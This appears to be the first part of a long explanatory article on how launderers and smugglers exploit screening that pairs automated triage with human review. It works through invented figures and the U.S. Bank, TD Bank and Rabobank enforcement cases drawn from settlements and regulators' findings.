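# How adversaries exploit screening that combines automated triage with human review: fraud, money laundering, customs and AI agents

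## How software and people share the work of screening

Banks, customs services and lenders handle far more cases than their staff could read, so they screen for crime in two stages. In the first, called automated triage, software sorts all the cases by risk. The risky-looking cases then go as alerts to a human reviewer, who decides what to do about each one. The rest get a low-risk verdict, and usually no person looks at them.

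US bank examiners work from a manual by the FFIEC, a council of federal bank regulators. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* acknowledges that no bank can detect and report all the potentially illicit transactions that pass through it. (The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.) Some illicit activity never triggers an alert, and some triggers alerts that reviewers reliably clear. These misses matter more when someone is trying to cause them, because a launderer or smuggler who finds such a gap can keep using it until the defender changes something.

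### One transfer and one container

Suppose a small furniture importer in Ohio receives $48,000 from a foreign company that has never paid it before. The bank's software typically has the amount, the sender, the country, the account's history and whatever the importer told the bank about its business. Some programs check the payment against fixed rules. Others, known in the FFIEC manual as intelligent systems, compare it with the customer's past activity and with similar customers. Both kinds produce a score or report a broken rule, and this payment triggers an alert because the result is above the threshold the bank's managers chose.

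An analyst opens the alert, often after the money has arrived, then reads the customer file, reviews earlier payments and perhaps searches the web for the sender. According to Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, the analyst can then discard the alert, refer it to the team that checks customers' backgrounds, or report it to the authorities.

In the United States that last step is the suspicious activity report. A bank must file one when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. It does not have to prove the crime, and it may not tell the customer. The bank has 30 days to file from when a review finds the activity suspicious, not from when the software flags it. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*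 (2026) counts 4.8 million reports that year. Most serve as an archive that investigators search once they have a suspect. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened that year began with a bank's filing of any kind.

In another invented example, a container of ceramic tiles is on its way to a port. The importer declares the shipper, goods, weight and value, and software scores the declaration. *GraphFC* (2023), a paper on detecting undervalued imports, describes how customs officials rank declarations by the likelihood of fraud and the money at stake, then inspect from the top of the list. If the container ranks high, officials may check its papers, scan it or open it, then release it, correct the bill or seize the goods. Otherwise, a lorry collects the tiles without inspection.

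The bank reviews every case that scores above a threshold, while customs works down a ranked list until the inspectors run out of time. The two methods work in nearly the same way when a bank sets its threshold based on how many cases its staff can review.

Banks give customers a risk rating that carries over from case to case and affects which rules apply and how soon they trigger an alert. A low-risk rating can therefore reduce scrutiny of later transactions, even after the facts behind it have changed. *Key Supervisory Findings on Transaction Monitoring* (2023), from Malta's anti-money-laundering supervisor, the FIAU, describes a shipping company that told its bank in 2008 to expect about €5 million a year. By 2018 it was moving €250 million. At another bank, a customer made transfers of €300,000 to €1 million within 14 days, but the rule triggered an alert only at €5 million over the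 same period. Ratings may soon matter more because US regulators have proposed rules under which banks would allocate resources by risk and concentrate on higher-risk customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). This is a sensible use of resources, but it would also make a low-risk rating more valuable to criminals.

### The chance of being caught

With two stages, an illicit case has to fail twice before anyone catches it:

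$$P(\text{caught}) = P(\text{flagged}) \times P(\text{reviewer acts} \mid \text{flagged})$$

*Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar formula to hospital staff who snoop in patients' records. It multiplies the chance that an intrusion raises a given type of alert by the share of those alerts that auditors review, then adds up the results for all types. The paper's model assumes that auditing an alert always exposes the intruder, while the formula above also allows for a reviewer who examines a case and clears it.

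In an example with invented figures, a bank has 1,000,000 transactions, of which 1,000 are illicit. The software flags 60% of the illicit transactions and 2% of the rest, which makes 600 + 19,980 = 20,580 alerts, 2.9% of them illicit. Reviewers act on 70% of the illicit alerts and so catch 420 illicit transactions. Of the 580 missed transactions, 400 never raised an alert and 180 raised one that a reviewer cleared.

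The 19,980 legitimate transactions that raised an alert are false positives. The term "false-positive rate" is confusing because statisticians use it for the share of legitimate cases that the software flags (2% here), while bankers usually use it for the share of alerts that are false (97% here). The second figure is so high mainly because crime is rare. If a fifth of the transactions were illicit, 88% of the same software's alerts would be genuine.

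Published figures for real banks are of the bankers' kind and are similar to the invented one. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) repeats industry estimates that more than 95% of alerts are false. Swift puts the share at roughly 70 to 95%, with 2 to 10% of alerts ending in a report. Napier AI, a seller of monitoring software, retells a case from a US government audit in which one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, investigated 60 and filed nine reports. These are estimates and anecdotes, not a survey of the industry. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) points out that outsiders have difficulty reproducing results because banks keep their transaction data confidential. Some systems produce a much smaller share of false alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) covers software that looks only for money mules, people who pass on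 criminal money through their own accounts. In live use, 61% of the old rule-based system's alerts were good, and the new system raised that to over 89%.

Banks count an alert as false when a reviewer clears it, so they record a reviewer's wrong clearance as an error by the software. In the invented bank, the 180 illicit transactions that reviewers wrongly cleared would also count as false positives, and the bank would report a false-positive rate of 98% when the true rate was 97%. The bank could not tell from that rate whether its reviewers were missing illicit transactions or its software was raising slightly more false alarms.

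### How many alerts a staff can read

Review capacity is the number of alerts that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) assumes 20 minutes per alert and six productive hours per shift, or 18 alerts a day for each analyst. At that pace, the 20,580 alerts in the example would take 1,143 working days, or a month's work for about 54 people. In one of the Rwandan study's hypothetical cases, simple rules produce about 533,000 alerts a day, which would require nearly 30,000 analysts. According to the study, analysts facing that many alerts would end up sampling them arbitrarily.

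A bank with too few reviewers can hire more, raise its alert thresholds, cap the number of alerts, as U.S. Bank did, or leave some alerts unopened. If the invented bank's staff had time for only half of their alerts and picked them at random, the second factor would drop from 70% to 35% and they would catch 210 cases instead of 420. Staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the hospital that Yan and colleagues studied, open patient records around 1.8 million times on a working day and set off more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officials can follow up.

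Reviewers usually inspect the most suspicious alerts first. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) argue in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* that any fixed order helps a determined attacker, who can choose the kinds of attack that rarely rank near the top. In their model, an attack succeeds if nobody inspects any of the alerts it raised. Their objection is strongest when the attacker knows the order, and the model assumes the attacker knows the defender's policy in full. Real launderers know less, though how much less varies widely between cases.

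### When the adversary moves

In the invented example, the criminals now switch to behaviour that the software flags only 5% of the time. The bank keeps the same software, thresholds and staff.

| Invented example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit transactions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Illicit transactions flagged | 600 | 50 |
| Legitimate transactions flagged | 19,980 | 19,980 |
| Total alerts | 20,580 | 20,030 |
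| Illicit share of alerts | 2.9% | 0.25% |
| Caught | 420 | 35 |
| Missed without an alert | 400 | 950 |
| Missed after review | 180 | 15 |

The number of illicit cases caught falls by 92%, while the number of alerts falls by less than 3%. Reviewers are about as busy as before and still act on 70% of the illicit alerts that reach them. A manager would see the drop in confirmed cases but could mistake it for a drop in crime.

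Criminals can instead try to lower the share of alerts that reviewers act on. Suppose the software still flags 60% of their 1,000 illicit transactions, but a good cover story leads reviewers to act on only 5% of those alerts. The bank then catches 30, about the same as before. Better software would help little, because reviewers would catch only 50 even if the program flagged every illicit transaction.

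### Structuring

All this assumes that criminals can find out what the software flags. Sometimes they have to probe it with harmless or inexpensive trials, a process researchers have modelled mathematically. In the simplest case, they can read what it flags in the law.

US banks must file a currency transaction report when a customer's cash transactions total more than $10,000 in a day. A report doesn't imply wrongdoing, and banks and other businesses filed 21.5 million of them in fiscal 2025. But criminals have reason to avoid one, because the main subject was connected to such a report in two thirds of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal branch opened that year, according to FinCEN. A person with $27,000 in drug money can avoid a report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Splitting cash this way to stay under the reporting threshold is called structuring.

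Banks can defend against structuring by monitoring cash transactions below the reporting threshold. The FFIEC manual gives the example of a bank that discovers its structuring filter flags only daily cash above $10,000, so it misses people who deliberately stay below that amount. The manual also describes better reports. One lists cash transactions within a range such as $7,000 to $10,000, and another flags deposits of around $3,000 when they add up to a larger sum, such as $30,000 over 15 days. These reports have an advantage over the $10,000 filter because each bank chooses its own settings and does not publish them. Banks must report transactions designed to evade the law, so the evasion itself is a ground for suspicion. Under guidance summarised in JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*, banks are still expected to detect and report structuring.

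Roland (2026), in *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, reported in July that the cash-reporting threshold dates from 1970 and that Treasury officials might take steps to raise it. A Senate bill described in ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) would raise it to $30,000. A higher threshold would save a lot of paperwork. GAO, Congress's audit office, cites an analysis showing that doubling the threshold would have cut cash reports by 65% in 2018. But the new threshold would also be public, and people who split up their cash to avoid reports could move it in larger amounts.

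### Why cleared cases teach the system nothing

Of the 965 misses in the right-hand column of the table, a reviewer cleared 15, and for each of these the bank has a note that the alert was false. In a diagram of the standard process by the consultancy PwC, the branch for such alerts ends "with no further work performed". The note may also contain little detail. US regulators encourage banks to document a decision not to report but do not require it, and under the guidance quoted in *The Federal Financial Institution Regulators' New Guidance on Filing Suspicious Activity Reports* (2025) a short statement is usually enough. Nobody reviewed the other 950 misses, so the bank has no record of those errors, and its statistics would look the same if there had been none.

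Software that learns from past cases can make this worse. If the bank trains it on old records and treats every unreported transaction as legitimate, the training data will include 965 illicit transactions labeled as legitimate.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) examines a version of the problem in insurance, where a company learns whether a claim was fraudulent only if it investigates. Insurers typically investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and never check the lowest-scoring ones. In the paper's simulations, a model updated in this way could fail to find the true pattern of fraud however many claims it processed. The paper's alternative is to select claims at random, with odds in proportion to the predicted chance of fraud, so that a claim scored at 2% is investigated one tenth as often as a claim scored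 at 20%. A model updated this way did learn the pattern. The evidence is limited to simulations in which fraudsters never react to the insurer. Real fraudsters do react and have reason to submit claims that will score low, so leaving those claims unchecked ought to be more dangerous in practice.

How much screeners learn about their mistakes varies by type of crime. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that banks learn about many missed cases of stolen-card fraud days later, when customers report payments they never made. With fraudulent account openings, according to *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), the bank eventually discovers the fraud it missed but never finds out whether the applicants it blocked were honest. Missed fraud comes to light because a victim complains, and money laundering and smuggling seldom have such a victim. Banks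 also get little feedback on the reports they do file, and in GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* industry representatives asked for more feedback on whether their reports were useful.

A bank can look for missed crime with random checks, which are full reviews of cases picked by chance, whatever their score. They are the only reviews that criminals cannot avoid by scoring low, but finding crime this way takes a lot of work when crime is rare. In the invented bank, 10,000 random checks of unflagged transactions, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 3,300 hours and find about four illicit transactions before the criminals adapted, or about ten afterwards. Below-threshold testing needs fewer reviews, because reviewers sample only the cases just under the alert line, where missed crime is likely to be more common. It would find the $9,000 deposits but miss anyone whose transactions score close to zero.

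## Activity that never reached a reviewer: U.S. Bank and TD Bank

U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the United States, ran below-threshold tests for about five years. The tests repeatedly found suspicious activity that the bank was missing, and in 2012 it stopped testing. TD Bank, the tenth largest, left most of its transactions out of automated monitoring. A launderer who had tried many banks moved most of his money through TD because, he said, its rules were the most permissive. Both banks accepted the main facts in settlements with US prosecutors.

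### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bancorp's *Form 8-K* (2018), a securities filing by the bank's parent company, reproduces the settlement and the facts the company agreed were true. In 2004 the bank began using a program called SearchSpace, which eventually raised alerts in two ways. A tool called the Security Blanket scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and a set of fixed rules called Queries checked for particular signs of laundering.

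On the software vendor's advice, the bank set the Security Blanket to produce a fixed number of alerts each month, whatever the scores. Under such a quota, the score needed to trigger an alert rises when more transactions look suspicious, so a payment that would have triggered an alert one month may not the next. U.S. Bank's quota was 1,500 a month in 2004. Although the bank then grew, its managers had cut the quota to 500 by 2009. They usually argued that investigators' time was better spent on Queries, which were more likely to find suspicious activity. That would have made sense if the bank had worked through the Query alerts, but it had only 22 Queries and capped alerts from the six that produced the most.

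For some of the wire-transfer rules, staff chose which alerts to investigate by an informal process that the bank did not write down until a regulator asked about it. In June 2013 the wire rules flagged more than 57,000 customers, perhaps with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) describes another limit, which prevented the Queries from flagging an account again for 90 days after an alert, however suspicious its later activity and even if the first alert had led to a suspicious activity report. A limited review of three Queries in 2013 concluded that this limit had suppressed about 6,900 useful alerts.

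The bank had only 25 to 30 investigators for much of this time, and still had about 30 in 2012, when it held more than $340 billion in assets. Documents from as early as 2005 show that staffing increasingly determined the limits on alerts, and describe this as a risk.

On 1 December 2009 the head of the anti-money-laundering department raised the problem with the chief compliance officer in a memo. Compared with 2007, the bank expected to file 47% more suspicious activity reports that year and receive 123% more inquiries from law enforcement, with 15.6% more staff. The memo described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin" and asked for a meeting about hiring. Getting no answer, the department head sent a similar memo the following April. Several months later the bank hired two investigators.

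The staff shortage affected even the review of customers in whom the authorities had already shown an interest. In July 2010 employees proposed reviewing customers named in subpoenas and other legal demands. They expected this to add 340 alerts a month. The department head replied that the bank could not take these on until it had the staff. The bank did not adopt the proposal at that time, or a narrower one limited to grand jury subpoenas.

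### What the tests found and why the bank ended them

By 2007 the bank had begun below-threshold testing on several Queries. The share of sampled cases that ended in a suspicious activity report gave it an estimate of how much suspicious activity its caps were keeping from reviewers.

According to the 2009 memo, investigators had tested 47 such cases by October and filed reports on 17. (The memo gives this as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%.) In November 2011 the employee in charge of testing wrote that the reporting rates for the four Queries tested had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year. FinCEN puts the overall average at 50%. *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, gives a range of more than 25% to as much as 80%. Swift estimates that 2 to 10% of banks' ordinary alerts end in a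 report. U.S. Bank was therefore discarding cases that were several times more likely to warrant a report than the alerts a typical bank investigates.

Members of the committee that set the thresholds wanted to lower them but had nobody to review the extra alerts. In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests instead. According to the committee's minutes, it did so because most of the customers found this way would eventually cross the threshold and be reviewed anyway. The employee who devised this explanation had admitted to a colleague that it rested on a small sample in which fewer than half the customers had crossed the threshold. The explanation also ignored how long the others would take to cross it. U.S. Bancorp accepted that the bank stopped the tests primarily because they kept showing high rates of missed activity that it lacked the resources to deal with. The employee who wrote the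 minutes left this reason out, partly because the regulator could ask to see them.

The tests cost little and worked well, but acting on the results meant hiring people. The 2009 memo had warned that a regulator "could very easily argue" that the results called for more reviews. After the bank decided not to pay for more reviews, each new test mainly added to the evidence against it.

An examiner from the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had repeatedly warned officials against basing the amount of monitoring on the number of staff. The officials did not disclose the caps, even when the OCC asked how the bank managed its alerts. A new head of anti-money-laundering arrived in July 2012 and ordered an end to the Security Blanket quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a fixed score threshold, but staff chose the score so that it would still produce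 about 500 alerts a month. An outsider who looked only at the settings would have seen a normal risk threshold. The Query caps lasted until 2014. That year, a new OCC examiner who had previously worked at the bank found signs that it was restricting alerts.

SearchSpace also did not cover the Western Union transfers that people without an account could make at the bank's branches from May 2009. The branches handled $582 million in Western Union transactions in 2012, about half of them for people who were not customers. Branch employees referred such transfers when they suspected money laundering, but nobody investigated the referrals until June 2013.

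Under an order from the OCC, the bank later reviewed six months of transactions from before it fixed these problems. The look-back produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 suspicious activity reports, covering about $719 million. About 9% of the alerts ended in a report, far below the rates in the tests. This is probably because the tests sampled only the cases closest to the cut-off on a few Queries, while the look-back included everything the caps had excluded, along with new rules and the Western Union gap. A below-threshold test can show that a threshold is too high, but the rate it finds can't be assumed to hold for all the cases below the threshold.

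The look-back can also be used to estimate roughly how many reviewers the bank lacked. At the Rwandan study's pace of 18 alerts a day for each analyst, about 11 more people would have needed six months to review the 24,179 alerts, not counting the longer work of investigating and writing up the 2,121 reports. By 2018 the bank had 228 people whose work included investigating alerts.

In February 2018 U.S. Bancorp agreed to pay $528 million to settle with prosecutors, who deferred two criminal charges for two years on condition that the bank kept to the agreement. The sum included a $75 million penalty from the OCC. Another $70 million went to FinCEN and $15 million to the Federal Reserve, for a total of $613 million. The settlement with prosecutors also covered the bank's failure to report Scott Tucker, a customer who ran an illegal lending business. His activity did reach an investigator,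 who told supervisors in 2011 that Tucker was hiding behind shell companies. The bank closed some of his accounts, but it filed no suspicious activity report until it received a subpoena two years later, and in the meantime it took in another $176 million from the business.

The bank's own figures are strong evidence that the caps hid reportable activity, since its investigators reviewed the cases and decided they deserved reports. The figures are much weaker evidence about what criminals knew. The facts U.S. Bancorp accepted about the caps mention no launderer who had heard of them, and outsiders would have struggled to discover a practice the bank was concealing from its regulator. But anyone whose transactions fell just below the cut-off benefited, whether or not they knew about it.

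### What TD Bank did not monitor

Senior anti-money-laundering staff at TD Bank knew about the U.S. Bank settlement. One executive told an internal committee that TD, by contrast, did a lot of work below each of its thresholds to see whether it should have filed reports. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as true when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, the bank had effectively stopped that work by the start of 2018. From then until 2022, it tested the threshold of only one of its roughly 40 rules.

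Threshold tests would in any case have missed TD's largest gaps, because the software never examined the transactions at all. The main ones were:

| Activity | What the software missed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic electronic payments through the automated clearing house (ACH), such as wages and bills | All of it | From about 2011 |
| Checks | Most of them | From about 2011 |
| Transfers between accounts at TD | All of them | From about 2011 |
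| Payments by individuals through Zelle, a money-transfer app | Everything until March 2020, and almost everything afterwards | From April 2017 |
| Large cash deposits by businesses | Deposits that several disabled rules would have flagged | 2011 to late 2022 |

Between January 2018 and April 2024, these and other exclusions left 92% of TD's transactions unmonitored. Those transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, or 74% of the total value. Most of that money was presumably legitimate, since ACH payments include wages, government benefits and household bills. FinCEN's investigation identified about $1.5 billion in suspicious transactions that TD had failed to report properly, less than 0.01% of the unmonitored total. The true amount may be higher, because nobody had yet reviewed all the transactions the software skipped. To find crime among them, TD would have needed new rules or random checks.

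TD's rules for Zelle would have looked adequate to anyone who did not read the settings. The bank had added Zelle to two rules designed for wire transfers. These rules flagged an account only when it received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but personal customers could send no more than $10,000 by Zelle in 30 days. Executives told the OCC that the bank was monitoring Zelle, while employees complained to one another that suspicious Zelle payments were getting lost among much larger wires.

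In 2011, TD disabled the rules on business cash to test and adjust their thresholds. It meant to switch them back on but left them off for more than a decade. Employees proposed monitoring ACH payments in 2012, and an executive refused. Another employee raised the lack of monitoring for both ACH payments and checks in 2019 and 2020, again without success.

Budget limits were a large part of the reason. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy known inside TD as the "flat cost paradigm". The bank spent less on its US anti-money-laundering work in fiscal 2021 than in fiscal 2018, while profits rose by about 26%. The two executives in charge of that work wrote in their self-assessments that they had succeeded in keeping to the policy.

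A new rule costs money to program, but it also produces alerts that somebody has to read. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) records that adding every high-risk country to TD's rules on cash machines would have raised the number of alerts from those rules by more than 250%. Managers reviewing the country rules approved only changes that would leave the number of false positives unchanged or reduce it. By that standard, a rule that caught more crime could fail because it also caught more honest customers, while removing a rule would nearly always pass. TD removed at least nine rules between 2014 and 2022 and added none. U.S. Bank had set a limit on alerts, and TD reached a similar result by limiting the budget. (TD admitted the facts in its plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's order.)

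### Da Ying Sze's cash

The U.S. Department of Justice says three networks moved more than $670 million through TD, although the amounts it gives for each add up to about $636 million. The largest by far belonged to Da Ying Sze, whom branch employees knew as David. His network laundered about $653 million in drug money and other criminal proceeds, about $474 million of it through TD between January 2018 and February 2021.

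Sze carried cash into a branch, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in accounts that other people had opened, many of them for shell companies. He then had the bank send the money on immediately, by wire or as official bank checks, which a bank issues against its own funds. On 21 July 2020, a camera at a branch in midtown New York recorded him conducting a $372,000 cash transaction while the account's owner sat in the background. He conducted another for $290,000 at a different branch that day, and the two visits produced 14 official checks.

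Until April 2021, TD also let customers exchange cash for an official check without first depositing it, so the transaction never appeared on an account statement. FinCEN found that the rules meant to cover such purchases did not trigger alerts for those above a certain value. Because of this gap, according to FinCEN, TD failed to file suspicious activity reports on more than $125 million in cash that the network used to buy official checks. TD could have closed the gap by requiring customers to deposit the cash first and by monitoring the largest purchases.

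Sze did not need to structure his deposits. TD filed currency transaction reports on them but usually named the account holder as the depositor. Its software filled in the account holder's details automatically, and branch employees did not correct them, although bank policy required employees to identify the person making the deposit. TD filed 564 inaccurate reports this way, covering about $413 million. FinCEN says these reports led investigators to waste time on the wrong people.

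He also gave branch employees more than $57,000 in gift cards, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 he moved through TD. He said the cards were meant to make sure the employees kept processing his transactions.

Head office had evidence of the network even though its activity was spread across about 100 branches. Throughout 2020, a monthly internal report on cash and official checks listed the network's accounts as extreme outliers. The February report showed that two of its companies had bought $8.5 million in official checks, nearly all with cash. The report went only to the executive responsible for the bank's compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, who did not read it carefully because she thought other executives received it too. According to FinCEN, her one comment that year was a request to receive the report quarterly.

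Branch employees also noticed the activity. In August 2020 one branch manager emailed another that the branch needed to shut it down. Later that year a manager appealed to several regional managers because tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the transactions. In February 2021 an employee who had seen the network buy more than $1 million in official checks in a day asked how this was not money laundering, and a back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is."

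Some employees used the proper channel, an internal referral to the anti-money-laundering department, though many of Sze's transactions prompted no referral. The team that received the referrals was short of staff and processed them by hand, so it often had a backlog. It tried to reduce the number of referrals, particularly those about people it had already heard of. In August 2020 a manager approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about a particular customer unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Several branches received this message about Sze's network, and some employees concluded that the bank had looked into the activity and found it acceptable.

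Reviewers therefore did see much of Sze's activity. TD eventually filed suspicious activity reports on about 70% of it, many of them late, but according to FinCEN only six named him as a subject. The disabled cash rules would have raised another 271 alerts on business accounts he controlled. Those alerts might have helped, but the department was already failing to act properly on the warnings it had. After deciding to close an account, the bank took nearly four months on average to do so. Another $168 million moved through accounts linked to Sze's network and to a network operating in Colombia after the bank had decided to close them.

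### The jewellery companies

The second network is a much better example of a software blind spot. Between March 2021 and March 2023, at least five shell companies that claimed to trade in diamonds, gold and jewellery moved about $123 million through TD. They deposited more than $122 million in cash into one main account, which raised no automated alerts. The disabled cash rule would have raised about 161 alerts in the first 13 months.

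The companies quickly moved about $120 million from the main account to their other accounts at TD. The bank had rules for money that leaves an account soon after arriving, but they did not cover transfers between TD accounts. An employee had pointed out the gap in 2019. TD classed the companies as high-risk because of their line of business and reviewed them periodically, but it had no stricter monitoring rules for high-risk customers. In 2015, the OCC had told TD to create such rules, but managers shelved the project, partly because of its cost.

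Branch employees sent two referrals about the companies, and in one they called the cash excessive for the industry. TD did not file a suspicious activity report until law enforcement contacted it in April 2022. By then, nearly $120 million had passed through the bank.

FinCEN describes what appears to be the same group. It says the sales team recognised that the cash made the relationship so lucrative, although the amounts made them nervous. It also says the software flagged some of the group's transactions, but investigators closed the alerts if the other party's name contained a word such as "jewels", because they assumed that companies in the same trade had a good reason to pay each other.

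### Colombia and the five insiders

The third network sent drug money and other funds abroad through cash machines. 

It collected money in accounts at several banks, wired it to about 30 accounts at TD and withdrew it in Colombia with TD debit cards. Between November 2019 and November 2022 it moved over $39 million this way. FinCEN links narcotics proceeds to at least one of the bank employees who helped launderers in this period.

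Each card had a daily withdrawal limit, so the scheme needed many cards. TD's policy allowed 15 per business account, but its systems didn't enforce that cap, and the network obtained as many as 46 for one account. Some branches accepted photocopies or screenshots of Venezuelan passports from people who were supposed to appear in person. TD also charged lower fees for withdrawals abroad than similar banks did.

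Five branch employees in New Jersey and Florida opened accounts for this network or for others that used the same method. They took bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account, issued cards, and unblocked cards that the bank's controls had stopped. Over $39 million went to Colombia through these accounts, in 194,940 withdrawals averaging about $200. Only two of the five employees opened accounts for this network, so this total overlaps with the network's $39 million but is not the same money. A single withdrawal would have looked ordinary, but the pattern across accounts did not. One employee opened dozens of accounts for foreign citizens at a single Miami address, and another opened more than 100 for people who were not present, including one while the branch was closed. The employees received some of the bribes by Zelle in their own TD accounts.

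A team of TD analysts had recognised the general method in April 2019. They studied 74 accounts and listed the branches where the activity was most common. They recommended training branch staff, searching for similar accounts, reviewing the rules for opening accounts and investigating possible inside help. The findings reached the most senior anti-money-laundering executives that year. Over the next 18 months TD adopted none of the recommendations, because they required extra staff and might affect what it called the "customer experience". Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

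TD did not identify the five employees' role until law enforcement arrested one of them in October 2023. It then tightened controls on opening accounts and issuing cards, and lowered withdrawal limits in certain countries, including Colombia.

### What the launderers knew

There is direct evidence that Sze chose TD deliberately. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Sze said he tried to launder money through numerous financial institutions, found that TD had by far the most permissive policies and procedures, and therefore used it for most of his funds. As a convicted launderer, he may have reasons to blame the bank. But TD accepted the statement, and about 73% of his network's money did go through TD. The bank's many branches around New York may also have helped.

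His account concerns policies and procedures, which he could learn about at the counter. Tellers took cash for other people's accounts and sold him official checks, so he could have discovered that TD was a good place to launder money without learning anything about its software. Nothing in the record shows that he knew TD had disabled its rules on business cash or left most transactions unmonitored.

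The evidence is more circumstantial for the Colombian network. It used TD accounts to withdraw about 70% of the money it moved to Colombia, which suggests that it preferred TD, and the loose card limits and low fees would explain why. At a meeting in September 2019, TD's managers acknowledged that other banks had introduced safeguards and that the criminals those banks shut out were turning to TD. The jewellery companies may also have moved to TD because another bank rejected them. FinCEN says that another bank closed their accounts within a month, at about the time they started using TD, but it does not say why they chose TD or whether they knew about the disabled rule.

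Some of TD's employees thought that criminals had discovered the weakness in its monitoring. In October 2021 a manager, asked by a colleague what "the bad guys" had to say about the bank, answered "Easy target" and blamed its old monitoring rules. The exchange is good evidence that employees knew about the weakness, but the manager was guessing what criminals thought.

### TD's penalties and repairs

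The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* (2024) charged the bank with conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate anti-money-laundering program, to file inaccurate currency transaction reports and to launder money. TD's US holding company pleaded guilty to related offences. The bank and the holding company agreed to a fine of about $1.43 billion and a forfeiture of $452 million. FinCEN imposed a separate $1.3 billion penalty and a four-year independent monitorship, under which a consultant must search TD's past transactions for suspicious activity the bank failed to report. The monitor also oversees a review of the whole program, and FinCEN required reviews of the bank's data and of its employees' role in the failures.

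TD was still making the repairs two years later. BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026) reported on 3 December that TD had spent $561 million on them in 2026 and expected to spend $350 million to $400 million in 2027. TD's chief executive, Raymond Chun, said the bank was confident in its progress and was shifting its focus to checking that the changes worked and would last. He expected management to complete its planned actions during 2027.

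## Customers marked as safe: Rabobank and NatWest

Some TD employees thought the message to stop referring Da Ying Sze's network meant that the bank had cleared it. A California bank owned by the Dutch group Rabobank made much the same idea a formal policy. It kept a list of "verified" customers whose alerts staff did not have to review. In Britain, NatWest cut a gold dealer's risk rating from high to low a month after the dealer began depositing large amounts of cash. Its investigators then kept closing warnings about the account until the police got in touch.

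### One verdict, many transactions

A standing clearance is a low-risk verdict on a customer or shipper that carries over to later cases. Banks rely on these verdicts because they cannot reinvestigate every customer with every payment, and most customers behave much as they did last year. But a wrong verdict then applies to everything the customer does until somebody reviews it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one bank judges each of a launderer's deposits afresh and has a 5% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the probability that it catches at least one of *n* deposits is

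$$1 - 0.95^n$$

The first bank catches 95% of launderers by their 60th deposit and 99.8% by their 120th. A second bank checks each customer once, catches 95% of launderers and clears the rest for good. After 60 deposits the two banks have caught the same share, but the second bank will never catch the launderers it missed, however many more deposits they make. Real banks fall somewhere between the two. If a rule misses one deposit or the bank accepts a cover story, the same will probably happen with the next deposit, so the chances of catching each one are never fully independent.

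### Rabobank's Verified List

*United States of America v. Rabobank, National Association*, the charge that federal prosecutors in San Diego filed in February 2018, describes a bank with at least 100 branches in California. Its branch in Calexico, about two blocks from the Mexican border, outperformed the others in its region because of cash deposits from Mexico. The OCC, which also regulated U.S. Bank and TD, had sanctioned Rabobank over its anti-money-laundering program in 2006 and 2008. In 2009 it told the bank that it would lift the second sanction, although transaction monitoring staff said little had changed.

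The bank's software repeatedly flagged high-risk customers, including some whom the bank had already named in suspicious activity reports, but the bank had too few people to review the alerts. For parts of 2011, three analysts handled about 2,300 alerts a month, and two investigators handled more than 100 investigations. Each analyst therefore had roughly 36 alerts per working day, twice the pace assumed in the Rwandan study of mobile money. According to the prosecutors, managers set a daily target for clearing alerts, and the head of the unit, George Martin, knew that staff could not meet it and still investigate properly.

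The Verified List made the target easier to reach because once the bank had verified a customer, staff did not need to review that customer's transactions again. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Bank Pleads Guilty, Pays Historic Penalty for Concealing Anti-Money Laundering Failures* (2018), this applied even if the software raised an alert or the customer's activity had changed dramatically since the check. Managers told staff to add accounts aggressively, and the list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 by 2012.

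U.S. Bank's caps had kept alerts from reaching reviewers. Rabobank's software did raise alerts, but once a customer was on the list of those marked as safe, the chance that a reviewer would act on one fell to about zero.

The prosecutors do not explain how staff chose which customers to verify. But an analyst with a daily target saves the most time by verifying the customers who trigger the most alerts, and those are likely to be among the riskiest. This may be why high-risk customers benefited from a list of supposedly safe customers. These high-risk customers included one of the Calexico branch's biggest depositors. Together they carried out at least $100 million in suspicious transactions, and the bank failed to report the transactions or was slow to close the accounts.

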